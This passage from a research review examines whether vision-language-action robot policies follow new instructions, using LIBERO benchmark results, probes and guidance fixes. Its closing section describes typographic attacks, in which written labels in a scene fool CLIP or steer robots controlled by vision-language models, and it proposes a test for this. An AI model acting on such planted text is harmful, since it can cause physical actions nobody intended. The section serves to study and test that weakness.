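Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recall memorised movements. That fits the position results, but their examples with nonsense instructions are too few to show that language has no effect. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a larger scale in *Encoded but Not in Control* by replacing instructions with unrelated sentences. π0.5's success fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on the Object suite and from 98.0% to 11.7% on the Goal suite.

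### Asking for something else in a familiar scene

Studies from 2026 mostly use the strictest of the four tests, which keeps the scene the same but gives a new, feasible instruction. Hou and Zhao wrote 59 new tasks for LIBERO scenes and tested π0.5 on each one 20 times. Its success rate was 93.8% on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

| What changed in the instruction | New tasks | Success |
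|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| The place to put it | 13 | 0.0% |
| The description of which object, by position | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action on a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

Success with new objects ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the task. Hou and Zhao think the model succeeds when a new instruction happens to resemble something in its training. But these success rates don't distinguish ignored goals from control failures, because a robot may head for the right object and then fumble an unfamiliar movement.

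Fang and colleagues separated failures to follow the instruction from failures of control by recording which object the gripper touched. In their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of attempts and completed the requested task in 13.2%. It completed the scene's original task, which was not the one requested, in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in only 4.7%. In one of the four suites, π0 touched the right object in 70.9% of attempts but completed the task in 34.4%, so much of its shortfall there came from poor control.

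Removing the usual object from the scene also raised π0.5's success on the same instructions from 24.4% to 54.4%, so it could already do many of these tasks but had been going to the familiar object instead.

Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. GR00T N1.7 is a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, and FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict future camera images. The table shows which object each policy went for after the instruction named a different one.

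| Policy | Setting | Requested object | Scene's usual object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | LIBERO | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | LIBERO | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Linear probes could still recover the requested object from the models' internal features with high accuracy. This suggests that the models encoded the goal but did not act on it. However, the test is easy to pass, because the instruction names the object in words and the features are likely to retain some trace of that name. The policy also has to connect the name to a place in the image.

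### Remembering where an object used to be

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six models and found that a policy can respond to an instruction without following it. When the instruction named a new object, OpenVLA-OFT and two other models still went to where the scene's usual target stood. The instruction did change the movements of π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, but they went to where the newly named object had stood in training, even though it was now elsewhere.

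This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 mostly reaches for the scene's usual object. Both findings could be right if the newly requested object once stood where the usual object now stands, because the robot would reach for the same spot either way.

Zhang and colleagues tested two routes inside π0.5 by which the instruction can affect the movement. One goes through the image features, which first take in the object's name, and the other goes directly from the instruction's tokens. They blocked one route at a time in 200 attempts where the requested object had moved. With neither route blocked, π0.5 reached the object 29 times. It reached the object 64 times with the direct route blocked, and never with the image route blocked. In the original scenes, it reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked. So π0.5 does locate the named object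 and use that information, but the remembered location usually has more influence on the movement.

### Making the instruction count for more

Fang and colleagues tried a correction similar to STEVE-1's classifier-free guidance, applied to the movements a that the model predicts with and without the instruction:

a = a_blank + ω (a_instruction − a_blank)

With ω = 1.5, π0.5 touched the requested object in 40.5% of attempts instead of 30.8%. When a separately trained model without language supplied a_blank, that rate was 46.3%, and the success rate rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. Randomly leaving out the instruction during training, as STEVE-1's developers did with goals, reduced performance. In the suite with new spatial instructions, the policy touched the right object in 9.5% of attempts, down from 39.3%.

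This correction strengthens every effect of the instruction, including its tendency to send the robot to a remembered location. Zhang and colleagues therefore strengthened the route through the image and removed the direct one. On LIBERO-PRO's Object tasks with moved objects, π0.5's success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Neither method required new robot data, so part of the failure came from how the models weighted information they already had. With either method, the robot still failed more than half the time.

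The other obvious remedy is more varied data, which has had mixed results so far. Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on five new tasks in familiar scenes, along with one original task, and success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%. When they included all 40 original tasks, it reached only 4%. *MESA* (2026) varies the objects and their positions from one episode to the next throughout its benchmark. Giving π0.5 a random instruction there greatly reduced its success rate, and it succeeded only when it happened to do the right task. This is good evidence that the same kind of model will depend on its instruction when it can't infer the task from the scene.

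### Scores from 2026 that don't settle the question

Newer models do better on LIBERO-Plus than the best released model in the original study, which scored 69.6% overall. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for ABot-M0, including 83.9% on reworded instructions, and *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) lists an average of 85.3% for OpenPI. But rewording leaves the task unchanged, so these scores don't show that the models follow a new goal. In a separate test of rewording, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* found success rates between 51% and 82%, and the model that did best on LIBERO-Plus ranked only fourth.

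A policy can also be sensitive to language without following it. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) added competing content to the instruction while keeping the task the same. Five of the seven models kept more than half of their normal success rate, but OpenVLA-OFT, which barely needs the instruction in the Object suite, kept only 0.4%.

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) concludes that current models don't reliably use instructions about how to move, and suggests that language may serve mainly to identify the task. If so, telling a robot to pour "slowly" may not change how it pours.

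### Policies that accept several forms of goal

Some policies accept goals in more than one form. OmniVLA, a navigation model from 2025, accepts images, text and positions. Equal success with each form would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a policy that ignored its goals would also score the same with all of them. The Temporal Representation Alignment policy scores similarly with text and with pictures, but this is evidence that the two are interchangeable only if the policy also acts differently when its goal is changed in the same scene.

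Position goals are useful for this check because the policy can use coordinates without CLIP or a language model. Suppose a robot reaches a mug when given the mug's coordinates, but goes to a bowl when given the word "mug". Its control is probably fine, and the fault lies in connecting the word to the object. If it goes to the bowl in both cases, the policy is probably ignoring its goal. The comparison should use the same starting positions for every form of goal and include a blank goal.

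### Writing in the scene

Written words can also mislead a policy that follows its goal. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues stuck a paper sign reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. Captions often repeat words visible in a picture, so reading those words probably helped CLIP during training.

A CLIP reward might score a sheet of paper with "red block in a drawer" written on it higher than an actual red block in a drawer, which would be another false positive. A label in a goal photograph could also influence an image-goal policy more than the labeled object does.

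A robot sometimes needs to read. Fang and colleagues' real robot had to choose between cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, which differ only in their printed surface. A policy should use the print on a can to identify it without treating every visible word as an object or a command.

Replacing CLIP's single vectors with a language model doesn't remove this weakness. Since 2025, researchers have reported that printed text in the camera's view can change what robots and vehicles do when a vision-language model controls them. How often this happens with vision-language-action models in ordinary homes and workshops is less clear. Neither LIBERO-Plus nor LIBERO-MOR adds written signs to its scenes. A simple test would put a label reading "block" on the mug, keep the instruction and objects the same, and record whether the robot picks up the mug or the block when asked for the block.
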